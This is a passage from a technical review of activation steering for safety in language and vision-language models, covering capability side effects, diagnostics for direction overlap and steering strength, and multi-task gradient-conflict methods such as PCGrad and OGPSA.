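TBOP's mathematical justification assumes that the directions it removes contain nothing useful. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, found a case where a similar assumption would fail badly. They computed the difference between the average text token and the average image token in Chameleon-7B, a model trained on both, and projected this direction out at the fifth layer while the model answered text-only questions.

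Removing the direction that separates text from images lowered accuracy by 27.6 points on a task about following written instructions around a grid, but raised it by 5.6 points on logical expressions. None of the 101 random directions produced such a gap when removed. Removing random directions that held as much of the activation's energy didn't produce it either, so the size of the change cannot explain the loss. The model apparently used the text-image direction to reason about space.

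The same projection lowered the grid score by only 2 points in LLaMA-7B, a text-only model with a matching architecture. Training on images seems to have made the direction useful, so the result of testing a direction on a text-only model may not hold for the vision-language version.

The two studies reached different results, but they also edited different layers. Zhang and colleagues edited an early layer, while TBOP edits the last one. A direction that is useful in the middle of a computation may no longer be needed by the end.

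### Removing text reading on purpose

Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Where Vision Becomes Text*, removed the ability to read text and measured what else changed. They painted out the text in copies of photographs containing signs, labels and screens. They then compared activations for the originals and the copies, and extracted the directions along which the differences varied most. In Qwen3-VL-4B, they projected five directions out of every token's activations at each of layers 17 to 19.

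Text-reading accuracy fell by 56 points, but counting accuracy rose from 91.4% to 95.7%. Accuracy on everyday scenes rose by 1 point, and accuracy on spatial questions fell by 2. Directions obtained by painting over random areas without text barely affected reading, so the painting itself did not cause the drop in reading accuracy. The researchers suggest that text signals had been interfering with counting. The readout formula allows such a gain when projection removes an unwanted contribution along with the direction.

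The other four models paid more:

| Model | Counting | Spatial questions | Everyday scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | +4.3 | −2.0 | +1.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | +2.9 | −3.0 | −14.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | +5.6 | −6.0 | −6.0 |
| Phi-4 | +4.3 | −13.2 | −12.5 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | −9.7 | −44.2 | −22.0 |

The layers and the number of directions differed between models, so this is not a strict comparison. But the two larger Qwen models received the same treatment, and one gained a point on everyday scenes while the other lost 14. The layer also mattered. In the 4B model, removing five directions at layer 18 alone lowered the score on everyday scenes by 13 points, while doing so at layer 17 lowered it by 1.

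The gain in counting is promising but uncertain. Steinberg and Gal tried 14 settings on the 4B model and chose the best one using the same benchmarks they report, which favours settings that did well by chance. Their two sets of results also differ for some settings. With five directions at layer 19, one set shows a gain of 4.8 points in counting and the other shows 0.2. Both sets show a gain of 4.3 points for the main setting.

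The main lesson for safety steering is that a direction can carry most of a model's ability to read but very little of its ability to count.

### Why a cosine is not enough

The obvious check is to compute a direction for each important task and measure its cosine similarity with the harmful direction. A high similarity is a good reason to investigate, but a low one is weak evidence that the intervention is safe.

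Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) tested this check in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. They steered three language models along directions for about 50 behaviours, such as thoroughness and refusal, and measured the effects on 67 behaviours. The cosine between two behaviours' directions explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best refinement of this measure explained 23%.

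Cosine similarity has a single value for each pair of directions, so it can't show when side effects depend on which behaviour is steered. Steering Gemma 3 4B to be more thorough made it admit uncertainty more often, but steering it to admit uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours that clearly affected each other, 18% to 26% had opposite effects like these. The direction that produces a behaviour may not be the one that later layers read.

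Ong and colleagues got better forecasts by estimating how a change at one layer would look a few layers later, then comparing that estimate with a classifier for each behaviour. For the effects they predicted would be strongest, they correctly forecast whether a behaviour would rise or fall in 68% to 78% of cases. Always guessing the more common outcome would have been correct in 50% to 58% of cases.

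A cosine can badly underestimate the damage from removing a direction, as it did in Chameleon-7B. Zhang and colleagues computed a second direction from the difference between grid questions and logic questions. Its cosine with the text–image direction was below 0.04, which would predict a loss of less than 0.2%. Yet removing the text–image direction lowered the grid task score by 27.6 points.

The opposite error is to assume that a model depends on any information a classifier can read from its activations. In BAGEL, a model that both understands and generates images, a classifier could read spatial information from one direction with 73% accuracy, but removing that direction did not selectively harm spatial reasoning, so the model didn't seem to depend on that information.

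### A check for overlap and contamination

The check below uses text reading as the example, but it works for any ability that might be mixed up with harm. It needs access to the model's activations and should use the same model, layer and tokens as the planned intervention.

1. **Compare the two sets of examples.** Record how often each contains printed text, an image, a particular topic or a particular prompt format. Then compute a second direction from closely matched pairs, and take its cosine with the original direction v. For comparison, split the original examples in half at random, compute a direction from each half and take their cosine. If the first cosine is much lower than the second, v probably contains something that the matched pairs removed.
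2. **Compute a direction for the suspected contaminant.** For text, use harmless photographs with and without their text painted out. Call the unit vector t, and measure its cosine with v. Paint over random areas in a separate set as a control.
3. **Estimate the effect on the task.** On harmless questions, compute g, the gradient of the correct answer's log-probability with respect to the activation. The predicted change is −(g·v)(v·h). Look at individual questions as well as the average, since gains and losses can cancel. This estimate includes both factors in the readout formula, but it is reliable only for small changes.
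4. **Remove the parts separately.** Subtract from v its component along t, and rescale the remainder to length one. Call this u. Project out v, t and u in separate runs. In a fourth run, subtract a random vector as long as the change that projecting out v would have made.

Each run should test how well the model reads text in harmless images and how often attacks using harmful images succeed. At least some of the attacks should contain no printed text, since impaired reading alone can defeat FigStep.

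| Result | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Removing t harms reading; removing u stops attacks and leaves reading intact | The examples contaminated v | Use u, or recompute v from matched pairs |
| Removing u stops attacks but still harms reading | Harmfulness and reading overlap in the model, or t missed part of the contamination | Try another layer, or steer only when needed |
| Removing t stops printed attacks, and removing u stops very few attacks of any kind | The defence worked by impairing reading | Look for a different harmful direction |
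| The random vector harms reading as much as v does | The change is too large for the model to tolerate in most directions | Reduce the strength before changing the direction |

If the second result appears, the test is worth repeating with several versions of t, computed from street signs, documents and screenshots. Steinberg and Gal found that directions computed from photographs of everyday scenes also suppressed reading in documents and infographics, but the most sensitive layer changed with the kind of text. A single version of t could therefore miss part of the text signal and make contamination look like a true overlap.

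## Checking whether the intervention is too strong

A strong enough push can damage a task even if it doesn't overlap with anything the task needs. It creates *off-distribution* activations, which are unlike any that later layers received in training, so those layers may process them badly.

Some of this damage is simple geometry. Before attention or an MLP reads an activation, a typical language model rescales it to a standard length. Suppose that a push of relative strength η is at right angles to the original activation. The activation becomes √(1 + η²) times as long, and rescaling then shrinks every signal that was already there:

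share of each original signal that survives = 1/√(1 + η²)

About 99.5% remains at a relative strength of 0.1, 89% at 0.5, 71% at 1 and 20% at 5. For small pushes the loss is about η²/2, where η is the relative strength, so doubling the strength quadruples the loss. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) proves that if the push on every token grows without limit, the model eventually makes the same prediction whatever the prompt.

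Shrinkage is probably not the only problem. An MLP is nonlinear, so an unfamiliar mixture of signals can activate neurons that none of the signals would activate alone.

### Calculating relative strength

The same steering coefficient can be weak at one layer and overwhelming at another, because the usual length of an activation differs between layers and models. Relative strength corrects for this:

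η = |α| × (length of the steering vector) / (average length of an activation at that layer)

If the vector has length 3 and α is 1.5, the change has length 4.5. At a layer where activations typically have length 15, the relative strength is 0.3. At a later layer where they typically have length 60, the same change has a relative strength of 0.075. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) scales the change to each token's own activation and tests strengths from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

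The average in the formula can make an intervention look weaker than it is, because the first token of a prompt in Llama and Qwen models often has a far longer activation than the rest. Suppose that 99 tokens have activations of length 20 and the first has one of length 2,000. The average is then about 40, so a push of length 10 appears to have a relative strength of 0.25, but its relative strength is 0.5 for almost every token. This example is realistic because the standard deviation of its lengths is about five times the average, close to what Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) measured across prompt tokens in Qwen2.5-7B in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*. Using the median or leaving out the first token avoids the problem.

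Raj's *How Far Can You Steer?* measures how closely relative strength tracks damage to ordinary language modelling. Across the 56 combinations of model, behaviour and steering direction chosen under the 3-point loss budget, the rank correlation between relative strength and the rise in language-modelling loss (the logarithm of perplexity) was 0.819, where 1 would mean that both put the combinations in the same order. Within single models, it ranged from 0.56 for Llama 2 to 0.91 for Llama 3.1. The correlation with drops in GSM8K score was weaker, at 0.57, which is unsurprising for a test with only 64 questions.

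This is good evidence that relative strength is worth reporting, but it doesn't show that excessive strength causes the damage. If the direction overlaps with useful information, a stronger intervention also does more harm. Raj's random-vector controls cannot separate the effect of strength from that of overlap, because they covered only behaviour.

### The validity-decay model

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, propose a formula for how capability falls as steering grows stronger. It rests on two assumptions:

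- On inputs that the model handles well, the activations at a given layer lie on or near a *manifold*, a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it.
- Later layers process an activation less reliably the further it lies from this surface. Stronger steering moves activations further away on average, and this accounts for most of the lost capability.

They write the average reliability, or validity, as a function of the steering coefficient m. For positive m,

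D(m) = (1 + (m − m₊)²/L)⁻ᵖ

Here m₊ is the point at which the line of steering meets the manifold, L sets how far the activation can move before validity falls much, and p sets how steeply it then falls. Negative m has its own three values. Capability depends only on this validity:

log-odds of a valid answer = βD(m) + b

The log-odds of a probability P are log(P/(1 − P)), and β and b are constants. For example, with β = 4, b = −1, m₊ = 0, L = 4 and p = 1, the probability of a valid answer is 95% without steering, 90% at m = 1, 73% at m = 2 and 45% at m = 4, and it levels off towards 27% as m increases further. The formula therefore predicts little harm at low strengths, then a steep fall and a plateau.

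Xu and colleagues tested the formula on Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B, steering them towards or away from psychopathy, power-seeking and ten everyday concepts. Each question had two prepared answers, one showing the trait and one its opposite. They added the probabilities of the two answers to get the probability of a valid answer, so that a shift from one to the other would not count as a loss. The fitted curves explained 96% to 99% of the variation in the log-odds.

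The close fit is limited evidence for the formula, because the formula has eight adjustable numbers and the measured curves are smooth humps. A better test is to fit the curve on one set of questions and use it to predict results on another. For steering vectors, 17 of 18 fitted curves explained at least 96% of the variation in the new results, and the other explained 37%. When the researchers changed the weights of Qwen2.5 7B directly, three of the six curves predicted results on the new questions worse than a flat line.

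Even a successful prediction doesn't show that distance from a manifold causes the loss, because the researchers never measured that distance. They also assumed that the steering direction doesn't overlap with capability, but in some cases a slight push in one direction improved the score. Xu and colleagues suggest that the unsteered activation was slightly off the manifold, but overlap would produce the same improvement. Because the formula has separate values for positive and negative steering, it could fit the curve under either explanation. It is useful for describing how capability declines, but it can't show what caused a particular loss.

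Taimeskhanov and colleagues find a similar curve with a different method. They prove that, in a simplified model that predicts its training data perfectly, the average loss rises with the square of the steering strength when the strength is small. There is no term proportional to strength because the model is already at the minimum of its average loss. They also steered eleven real models, tested them on a million tokens of web text, and found the same U-shaped curve, with a plateau at high strength.

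The proof concerns an average over all the training data. On a single task, a small push can have an effect proportional to its strength, as the overlap formula predicts, while gains on other inputs cancel it out in the average. The difference between the single-task effect and the average effect is useful for diagnosis.

### Turning and lengthening an activation

Adding a vector to an activation usually changes both its direction and its length. Aparin and Gaintseva separated the two in seven text-only models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They trained classifiers to recognise truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity from activations. Classifiers given only the direction did about as well as those given the whole activation, while those given only the length did little better than chance.

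They then turned each activation until it had a chosen cosine with the steering direction, and set its length separately:

h' = β|h|(γv + √(1 − γ²)u)

Here γ is the chosen cosine, u is a unit vector along the part of h perpendicular to v, and β is the new length divided by the old one. The table shows average results for β = 1 and β = 1.2. I calculated the second column for an activation that starts perpendicular to v and keeps its length.

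| Target cosine γ | Relative strength | Perplexity, same length | Perplexity, 20% longer | Gain in target behaviour, same length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 1.10× | 1.12× | 1.6 points |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 1.71× | 1.69× | 6.0 points |
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 7.98× | 6.21× | 6.7 points |
| 0.7 | 0.76 | 152× | 84× | 3.5 points |

At the highest strength, a modest increase in the activation's length cut perplexity from 152 times the normal level to 84 times, but a model is useless at either level. At a cosine of 0.3, lengthening made almost no difference. Turning the activation less is a better remedy. Raising the cosine from 0.3 to 0.5 gained less than one point of the target behaviour and multiplied perplexity by more than four.

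The study does show that relative strength is an incomplete measure of damage. At a cosine of 0.7, lengthening the activation by 20% raises the relative strength from 0.76 to 0.85, yet perplexity nearly halves. Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer activation has more room for other information. There may be a simpler explanation. The next layer rescales its input, so the activation's length doesn't affect the layer's output. That output is then added to the activation, and it is smaller relative to a longer one, so any errors the steering causes in the layer do less damage to the final output.

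Adding a vector at right angles to an activation lengthens it, while projection always shortens it. In the street sign example, projection reduced the length from 5 to 4. In these experiments, shortening activations by 10% made perplexity worse when they were turned through a large angle, but hardly mattered when the angle was small. The experiments turned activations towards a direction at every token, so the results may not apply to projection.

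### Straight lines through a curved space

Ordinary steering moves activations in a straight line, but the manifold may be curved. In Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, the activations for the days of the week lie roughly on a circle. Monday and Thursday are three sevenths of a turn apart, so on a perfect circle the midpoint of the straight line between them would be only 22% of the radius from the centre, where no day lies.

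In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared straight and curved paths on questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the activations for each answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They then moved the model's activation from one answer to another in 50 steps, either straight across or along the curve, and recorded the probabilities of the possible answers at each step.

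Along the curve, the model's answer passed through the days in order. Along the straight line, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and sometimes an unrelated token became likelier than any single day near the path. The researchers also measured how far the answer probabilities strayed from those that the model produces without steering:

| Task | Straight path | Curved path |
|---|---|---|
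| Days of the week | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

On average, the curved paths stayed 2.8 times closer to natural outputs. Wurgaft and colleagues conclude that ordinary steering has side effects because it treats a curved space as flat, and that researchers should look for the right geometry rather than the right direction.

Their experiments support this for concepts with a known order, but not yet for safety steering, because they did not test refusal and it is unclear what curve a refusal should follow. They also measured only the answers to the question being steered, so the results don't show that a curved path would protect arithmetic or text reading.

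Curvature should also matter less for small pushes. A small step of length s along the tangent to a circle of radius R ends about s²/(2R) outside the circle. A step of 0.1R ends 0.5% of the radius outside it, while a step of R ends 41% outside. If a gentle intervention causes a loss, overlap is a more likely explanation than curvature.

### Telling excess strength from overlap

The most informative experiment is to steer in both directions at a range of strengths. For small pushes, overlap should change a task's loss in proportion to strength, and reversing the push should reverse the effect. Damage from excess strength should grow roughly with the square of strength and be similar in both directions. At each strength, the two parts are

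one-sided part = (change in loss with +v − change in loss with −v)/2

two-sided part = (change in loss with +v + change in loss with −v)/2

Loss here means the average negative log-probability of the correct answer, which can change before the model starts getting questions wrong. Suppose that at a relative strength of 0.1, the loss rises by 0.05 with +v and falls by 0.03 with −v. The one-sided part is then 0.04 and the two-sided part is 0.01. At a strength of 0.4, the one-sided part should be four times as large and the two-sided part sixteen times as large, so both would be 0.16. Overlap would then explain most of the damage at a strength of 0.1 but only half at 0.4.

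This also shows when it is worth reducing the strength. Halving it from 0.4 to 0.2 would cut the two-sided part to a quarter but the one-sided part only to a half. If the intended effect is also proportional to strength, it would fall by about half as well, so weaker steering does not improve the trade-off with overlap.

For projection, the equivalent experiment removes a fraction k of the component along v, with k running from −1, which doubles the component, to 1, which removes it. Projection at a single layer is rarely too strong for harmless inputs, since its relative strength is the absolute value of the cosine between the activation and v. Fixed vectors, SAE features set to high values and changes repeated at many layers are more likely to be too strong.

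A one-sided loss is good evidence of overlap, but a two-sided loss doesn't rule it out. Some tasks may need a signal to have a particular value, so pushing it in either direction hurts performance. Comparing against random vectors helps settle these cases.

Random vectors used as a control must at least have the same length as the real vector. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) rescaled random vectors this way for a test on maths problems. Accuracy was 62.4% with the random vectors and 65.9% with vectors computed for each language. Another comparison in the paper used random vectors of length 1, which is a fair control only if the real vectors are about that long.

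Vectors of equal length can still disrupt a model by different amounts, so the comparison should also include random vectors matched for disruption. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi et al., 2026) measured how sharply a model's loss on a target behaviour curves in different directions. Across 36 combinations of model, behaviour and layer, the steepest curvature it found was 50 to 3,727 times the shallowest. For small pushes, a push in the least sensitive direction would therefore need to be 7 to 61 times as long as one in the most sensitive direction to have the same curvature effect.

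Which tasks get worse also matters, but some tasks, such as arithmetic, are more fragile than others. The losses under matched random vectors provide a baseline for each task. For example, if random vectors lower scores by 12 points on arithmetic and 3 on text reading, while v lowers them by 13 and 11, then most of the arithmetic loss is general disruption, but about 8 of the 11 points lost on text reading are specific to v.

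| Result | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Every task falls, and random vectors of equal length do similar damage | The change is too strong | Lower the strength |
| Every task falls, but only random vectors matched for disruption do similar damage | The model is unusually sensitive along v | Lower the strength, or try another layer |
| One task falls even at low strength, and random vectors don't reproduce it | v overlaps with something that task needs | Check the examples and correct the direction |
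| One task falls at low strength, and the others follow as strength rises | Both | Lower the strength until the others recover, then correct the direction |

By these criteria, ASTRA's broad losses on LLaVA-OneVision look like the result of too strong an intervention. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, with α a tenth as large, ASTRA reduced text reading but not recognition. If the text-reading loss is real, overlap is the better explanation, though the intervention may also have been too strong for a fragile ability.

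## What multi-task learning found about tasks that share a network

A language model learns to read, calculate and refuse with a single set of weights, so training that improves one ability can change the others. Researchers in multi-task learning have studied this problem since the 1990s by comparing one network trained on several tasks with networks trained on one task each. Their results offer a starting point for predicting what steering will disturb.

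### How tasks help each other

*Multitask Learning* (Caruana, 1997) gives the classic account of why sharing a network can help. In one experiment, a small network steered a simulated vehicle from a single line of 32 pixels. Caruana added eight outputs, such as the position of the road's left edge and the number of lanes. All nine outputs used the same *hidden layer*, a set of intermediate values that the network computes from the image. With the same training images and only the extra labels added, the steering error fell by 16% compared with the best network that learned steering alone.

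The extra labels probably helped because the position of the road's edges is useful for steering but hard to learn from steering labels alone. Training on the edge labels pushes the hidden layer to represent the edges, and the steering output can then use that representation. To test this, Caruana shuffled the extra labels among the images. The network still had nine outputs, but the extra labels no longer matched the images, and the benefit disappeared.

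Caruana also found cases where sharing a network seemed to hurt performance. One network predicted what a robot would sense after moving 1, 2, 4 or 8 metres. Learning all four distances together cut the error at 8 metres by 11%. It raised the error at 1 metre by 3%, but that increase was small enough to be chance. Caruana suggested that joint training may improve performance on hard tasks while reducing it on easy ones, because easy tasks are already learned well and so can more easily get worse than better.

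Performance also often dropped when the shared hidden layer was much smaller than the separate layers combined. A network with a large enough hidden layer can keep tasks partly separate. When Caruana trained one network on 120 artificial functions, similar functions used the same hidden units, while unrelated ones tended to use different ones.

### Gradient conflict and negative transfer

Later researchers looked for the source of the harm in the training steps themselves. A task's *gradient* lists how fast its loss rises as each weight increases, and training moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction. For two tasks with gradients g₁ and g₂,

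gradient cosine similarity = (g₁·g₂) / (|g₁| |g₂|)

A small step that helps one task also helps the other if the cosine is positive, and hurts it if the cosine is negative. The negative case is called *gradient conflict*. *Negative transfer* means that a task ends up performing worse after joint training than it would have if the network had learned only that task.

Take a network with just two weights, and let the gradients be g₁ = (10, 0) and g₂ = (−3, 4). Their cosine is −30/(10 × 5) = −0.6, so they conflict. Ordinary training adds them to get (7, 4) and moves the weights by, say, −0.01 times that sum. For a small step, the losses change by

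task 1: −0.01 × (10 × 7 + 0 × 4) = −0.70

task 2: −0.01 × (−3 × 7 + 4 × 4) = +0.05

Task 2 gets worse because task 1's gradient is much longer. In general, the task with the shorter gradient gets worse when the longer gradient's length, multiplied by the size of the negative cosine, exceeds the shorter gradient's length. Here 10 × 0.6 = 6, which is more than 5. If both gradients had length 5 and the cosine were the same, both tasks would improve despite the conflict.

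### PCGrad

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, proposed a way to remove conflicts, called PCGrad (short for "projecting conflicting gradients"). It is the same operation as projection in steering, but it acts on the gradients during training:

1. Compute each task's gradient separately.
2. Compare each gradient with those of the other tasks, in random order.
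3. Where the cosine is negative, subtract the component along the other gradient: g₁' = g₁ − (g₁·g₂ / |g₂|²) g₂. Otherwise change nothing.
4. Add up the modified gradients and take the step.

In the example,

g₁' = (10, 0) + 1.2 × (−3, 4) = (6.4, 4.8)

g₂' = (−3, 4) + 0.3 × (10, 0) = (0, 4)

The sum is (6.4, 8.8). With the same multiplier of 0.01, both losses now fall, task 1's by 0.64 and task 2's by 0.16. The total falls by 0.80, compared with 0.65 before, but only because the step is longer. If the step were as long as the plain sum's, PCGrad would lower the total by about 0.59. For small steps of equal length, the plain sum always lowers the total the most, while PCGrad spreads a smaller improvement more evenly between the tasks.

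Yu and colleagues argue that conflicting gradients, which "are not detrimental on their own", do harm when one gradient is also much longer than the other and the loss has high curvature, meaning that its slope changes quickly as the weights move. In that case, the calculation above overestimates the gain for the dominant task and underestimates the damage to the other. They prove that, for two tasks, a PCGrad step lowers the total loss at least as much as an ordinary step if the conflict, the curvature and the step size are all large enough.

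In early results on a benchmark of 50 robot manipulation tasks, networks trained with PCGrad learned roughly 70% of the tasks, while networks trained jointly in the ordinary way learned fewer than half. Separate networks also reached 70%, but needed about 15 million more training samples. On 20 image classification tasks, PCGrad reached 71% accuracy, compared with 67.7% for separate networks.

PCGrad has weaknesses, though. If two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, each projection removes the whole gradient and training stops, even when one gradient is much longer and the total loss could still fall. With three or more tasks, removing one conflict can create another. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) notes that PCGrad relies on comparing gradients in random order to work well, and suggests that removing the conflicting part may therefore not always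 be right.

### Which vision tasks help each other

In *Which Tasks Should Be Learned Together in Multi-task Learning?* (2019), Standley, Zamir and colleagues directly measured the final effect of sharing a network. They used about four million images of building interiors and five tasks: labelling the objects in a scene (segmentation), estimating depth and the direction each surface faces (surface normals), finding distinctive points (keypoints) and finding edges. They trained a network on each pair of tasks and compared it with two single-task networks half its size, so that the total computation was equal. They repeated the comparison at two network sizes, about 4 million and 16.5 million parameters.

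The table shows how much better or worse a task did when it shared a network with another.

| Task measured | Trained with | Small network | Large network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edges | Segmentation | −34.6% | +27.8% |
| Depth | Segmentation | −5.4% | +3.0% |
| Keypoints | Surface normals | +1.4% | +89.0% |
| Segmentation | Surface normals | +8.5% | +10.8% |
| Surface normals | Segmentation | −11.3% | −2.8% |
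| Surface normals | Keypoints | 0.0% | −10.1% |

Averaged over all pairs, sharing lowered performance by 1.15% in the small network and raised it by 13.54% in the large one. A few very large gains on edges and keypoints account for the higher average. Sharing hurt performance in 9 of the 20 comparisons with the small network and 8 of the 20 with the large one, and the median effect was a gain of about 1.4% in both. These individual results don't support Standley and colleagues' conclusion that tasks are much more likely to benefit from sharing in a larger network.

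The results for the two network sizes were barely correlated (0.08). Standley and colleagues trained one network for each combination, so chance differences between training runs may have lowered the correlation. But the effects on edges were large enough to suggest that the same two tasks can compete in one network and cooperate in another.

Training two tasks together often helped one but not the other. Learning surface normals improved all four of the other tasks at both network sizes, but performance on surface normals usually got worse. Obvious similarity between tasks was also a poor predictor of whether they would help each other. Depth and surface normals both describe three-dimensional shape, yet training them together in the small network slightly lowered their average performance.

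When all five tasks shared one small network, their loss was 19% higher than when each had its own network of the same size. The difference almost vanished when the five separate networks together used only as much computation as the shared one. Much of the 19% therefore reflects how little computation each task had in the shared network, rather than conflict between particular tasks.

### Conflict and final performance

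In *ForkMerge*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found only a weak relationship between gradient conflict and negative transfer, although the two should occur together if conflict caused the transfer. They trained a network to recognise objects in one style of picture, such as paintings or quick sketches, with pictures in other styles as an extra task. From the same partly trained network, they took single joint training steps, each with a different weight on the extra task, and measured accuracy on new pictures after each step. Negative transfer was sometimes worse when the gradients agreed closely.

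Conflicting gradients can be useful. Weight decay, a standard technique that pulls every weight towards zero, often has a gradient that opposes the task's. It slows progress on the training examples but limits how much the network memorises them, so performance on new examples can improve. Jiang and colleagues found that an extra task can have a similar effect.

Jiang and colleagues suggest a different explanation for negative transfer, which is that the extra task can make the training data less like the test data. For paintings, a little weight on the other styles helped and too much hurt. Sketches look very different from the other pictures, and any weight on the other styles hurt. A better weight can therefore fix the loss on paintings, but sketches need separate training or a more closely related extra task. Jiang and colleagues measured the mismatch only indirectly, through the network's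 confidence on test pictures.

*Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?* (Mueller, Dredze and Andrews, 2024) also distinguished progress in training from performance on new examples. More conflict was associated with worse progress in training but had little or no relationship with final performance. Sharing affected performance early in training. In one experiment, a network learned to classify half of a set of clothing images, either on its own or together with the other half. Sharing improved its accuracy on new images while its training loss was still more than a thousand times its final value. When the researchers scrambled the labels on the second half, sharing reduced accuracy just as early. Ending conflicts late in training is therefore unlikely to undo most negative transfer.

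Methods that remove conflict between tasks also lost much of their apparent advantage in later comparisons. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, tested the simplest approach, which adds the task losses together. With standard single-task regularisation and stabilisation techniques, it matched or beat the complex optimisers on popular supervised and reinforcement learning problems. Xin and colleagues reported a similar failure of special optimisers in the same year. Kurin and colleagues suggest that these optimisers work partly as regularisers, which fits the comparison with weight decay. PCGrad's large early gains may therefore be partly due to weak baselines.

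Some later experiments still favour PCGrad. In *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction*, Kang (2025) trained one network to predict several properties of alloys, with 52,388 samples for electrical resistivity and only 800 for hardness. Sharing the network lowered the explained variation in hardness from 83% to 72%, and PCGrad raised it to 86%. Yet the gradients were 66 to 75 degrees apart, so their cosines were positive, between about 0.26 and 0.41. PCGrad changes nothing when the cosine is positive, so the gradients must have conflicted at some individual steps despite these figures. The result also fits the argument by Yu and colleagues that PCGrad should help most when there is a large imbalance between tasks.

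Most of this evidence comes from small networks with a separate output for each task, whereas a chat model shares everything across tasks. *Do Text-to-Text Multi-Task Learners Suffer from Task Conflict?* (Mueller, Andrews and Dredze, 2022) compared the two designs using T5, a language model from Google, and found similar effects. Joint training lowered the score on MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, by 2.1 points with separate outputs and by 1.6 with everything shared. It raised the score on RTE, a much smaller data set that tests nearly the same thing, by 3.7 and 9.1 points respectively, probably because the model could use what it had learned from the larger data set.

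### Comparing gradients on the same inputs

The choice of inputs may explain some of the disagreement. Zhang and Cheng (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning*, argue that the cosine between two gradients reveals how the tasks are related only if both gradients come from the same inputs. Otherwise it may reflect differences between the inputs. They define the overlap between two data sets as

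overlap = (inputs in both sets) / (inputs in either set)

Zhang and Cheng tested the idea on networks that predict the properties of molecules. In one data set, each of 1,427 drugs had labels for 27 kinds of side effect, so every task used the same drugs (100% overlap). The cosine between two tasks' gradients had a correlation of 0.94 with how often the two side effects occurred together. They then gave the tasks increasingly different sets of drugs. The correlation stayed above 0.65 when the overlap was above 40%, but below 30% overlap it fell under 0.25 and was no longer statistically significant.

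The cosine between two tasks' gradients also predicted whether joint training would help, with a correlation of 0.71. Pairs with a cosine above 0.05 gained 2.3% on average from sharing a network, while those below 0.02 lost 1.8%. The second group includes pairs whose gradients were almost at right angles, so some of the harm may have come from unrelated tasks rather than conflicting ones.

This could help explain the weak relationship in *ForkMerge*, where the tasks used different pictures. It probably isn't the whole explanation, because one benchmark in the 2024 study by Mueller and colleagues was a set of face photographs, each labeled for all 40 tasks.

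Zhang and Cheng also overstate their case when they say that gradients on separate inputs carry no information about how tasks are related. The two halves of the clothing data shared no images but were the same task, so their gradients would almost certainly have agreed. The 30% threshold comes from molecular data and may be quite different for language or images. In one of their own data sets, overlap averaged only about 20% but the correlation was still 0.67, which they attribute to the pairs with more overlap. Their result is a good reason to compare tasks on shared inputs, but not to rely on an exact threshold.

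### Protecting general ability during safety training

Safety training raises the same problem, since it can make a model worse at tasks that have nothing to do with safety. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, treated part of this loss as gradient conflict. Their method, OGPSA, works as follows:

1. Take small sets of ordinary examples, such as 200 on helpfulness and 200 on truthfulness, and compute the gradient of the model's loss on each set.
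2. Turn these gradients into unit vectors u₁, u₂, … at right angles to one another.
3. Remove the safety gradient's component along each of them: g' = g − (g·u₁)u₁ − (g·u₂)u₂ − …
4. Update the weights with g', and recompute the reference gradients every few steps.

If the step is small enough, OGPSA's update leaves the losses on the reference examples unchanged, even though the safety examples are different from the reference examples. Zhang and Cheng's condition applies to using a cosine to draw conclusions about two tasks, whereas OGPSA only requires predicting how an update will affect the reference losses.

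Sun and colleagues tested OGPSA with two common stages of safety training. The model first learned from examples of good answers, then from pairs of better and worse answers. The table shows scores for Qwen2.5-7B, where higher is better.

| Test | Before safety training | Ordinary safety training | With OGPSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests (StrongReject) | 44.8 | 95.5 | 97.1 |
| Harmful requests (WildChat) | 16.0 | 65.8 | 63.6 |
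| Following instructions (IFEval) | 64.3 | 51.9 | 64.0 |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 3.3 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Misleadingly altered text (AdvGLUE) | 77.6 | 66.9 | 72.4 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 73.5 | 72.1 | 70.6 |

OGPSA restored almost all of the lost ability to follow instructions, but the MMLU score fell slightly further. On Llama 3.1 8B, it recovered about 14 of the 24 points lost on instruction following, but the WildChat safety score fell from 59.4 to 45.8.

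The paper's headline figure, the average percentage change across ten safety and capability tests, makes the improvement look broader than it is. OGPSA raised this average from 34% to 43% for Qwen, but most of that increase comes from SimpleQA, where the score rose by only 2.5 points. Because the model started at 3.3% on that test, a small change in its score is a large percentage change.

*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to reasoning models. It trains on safety and reasoning problems together. It projects the safety gradient only when the safety and reasoning gradients conflict, then adds the two.

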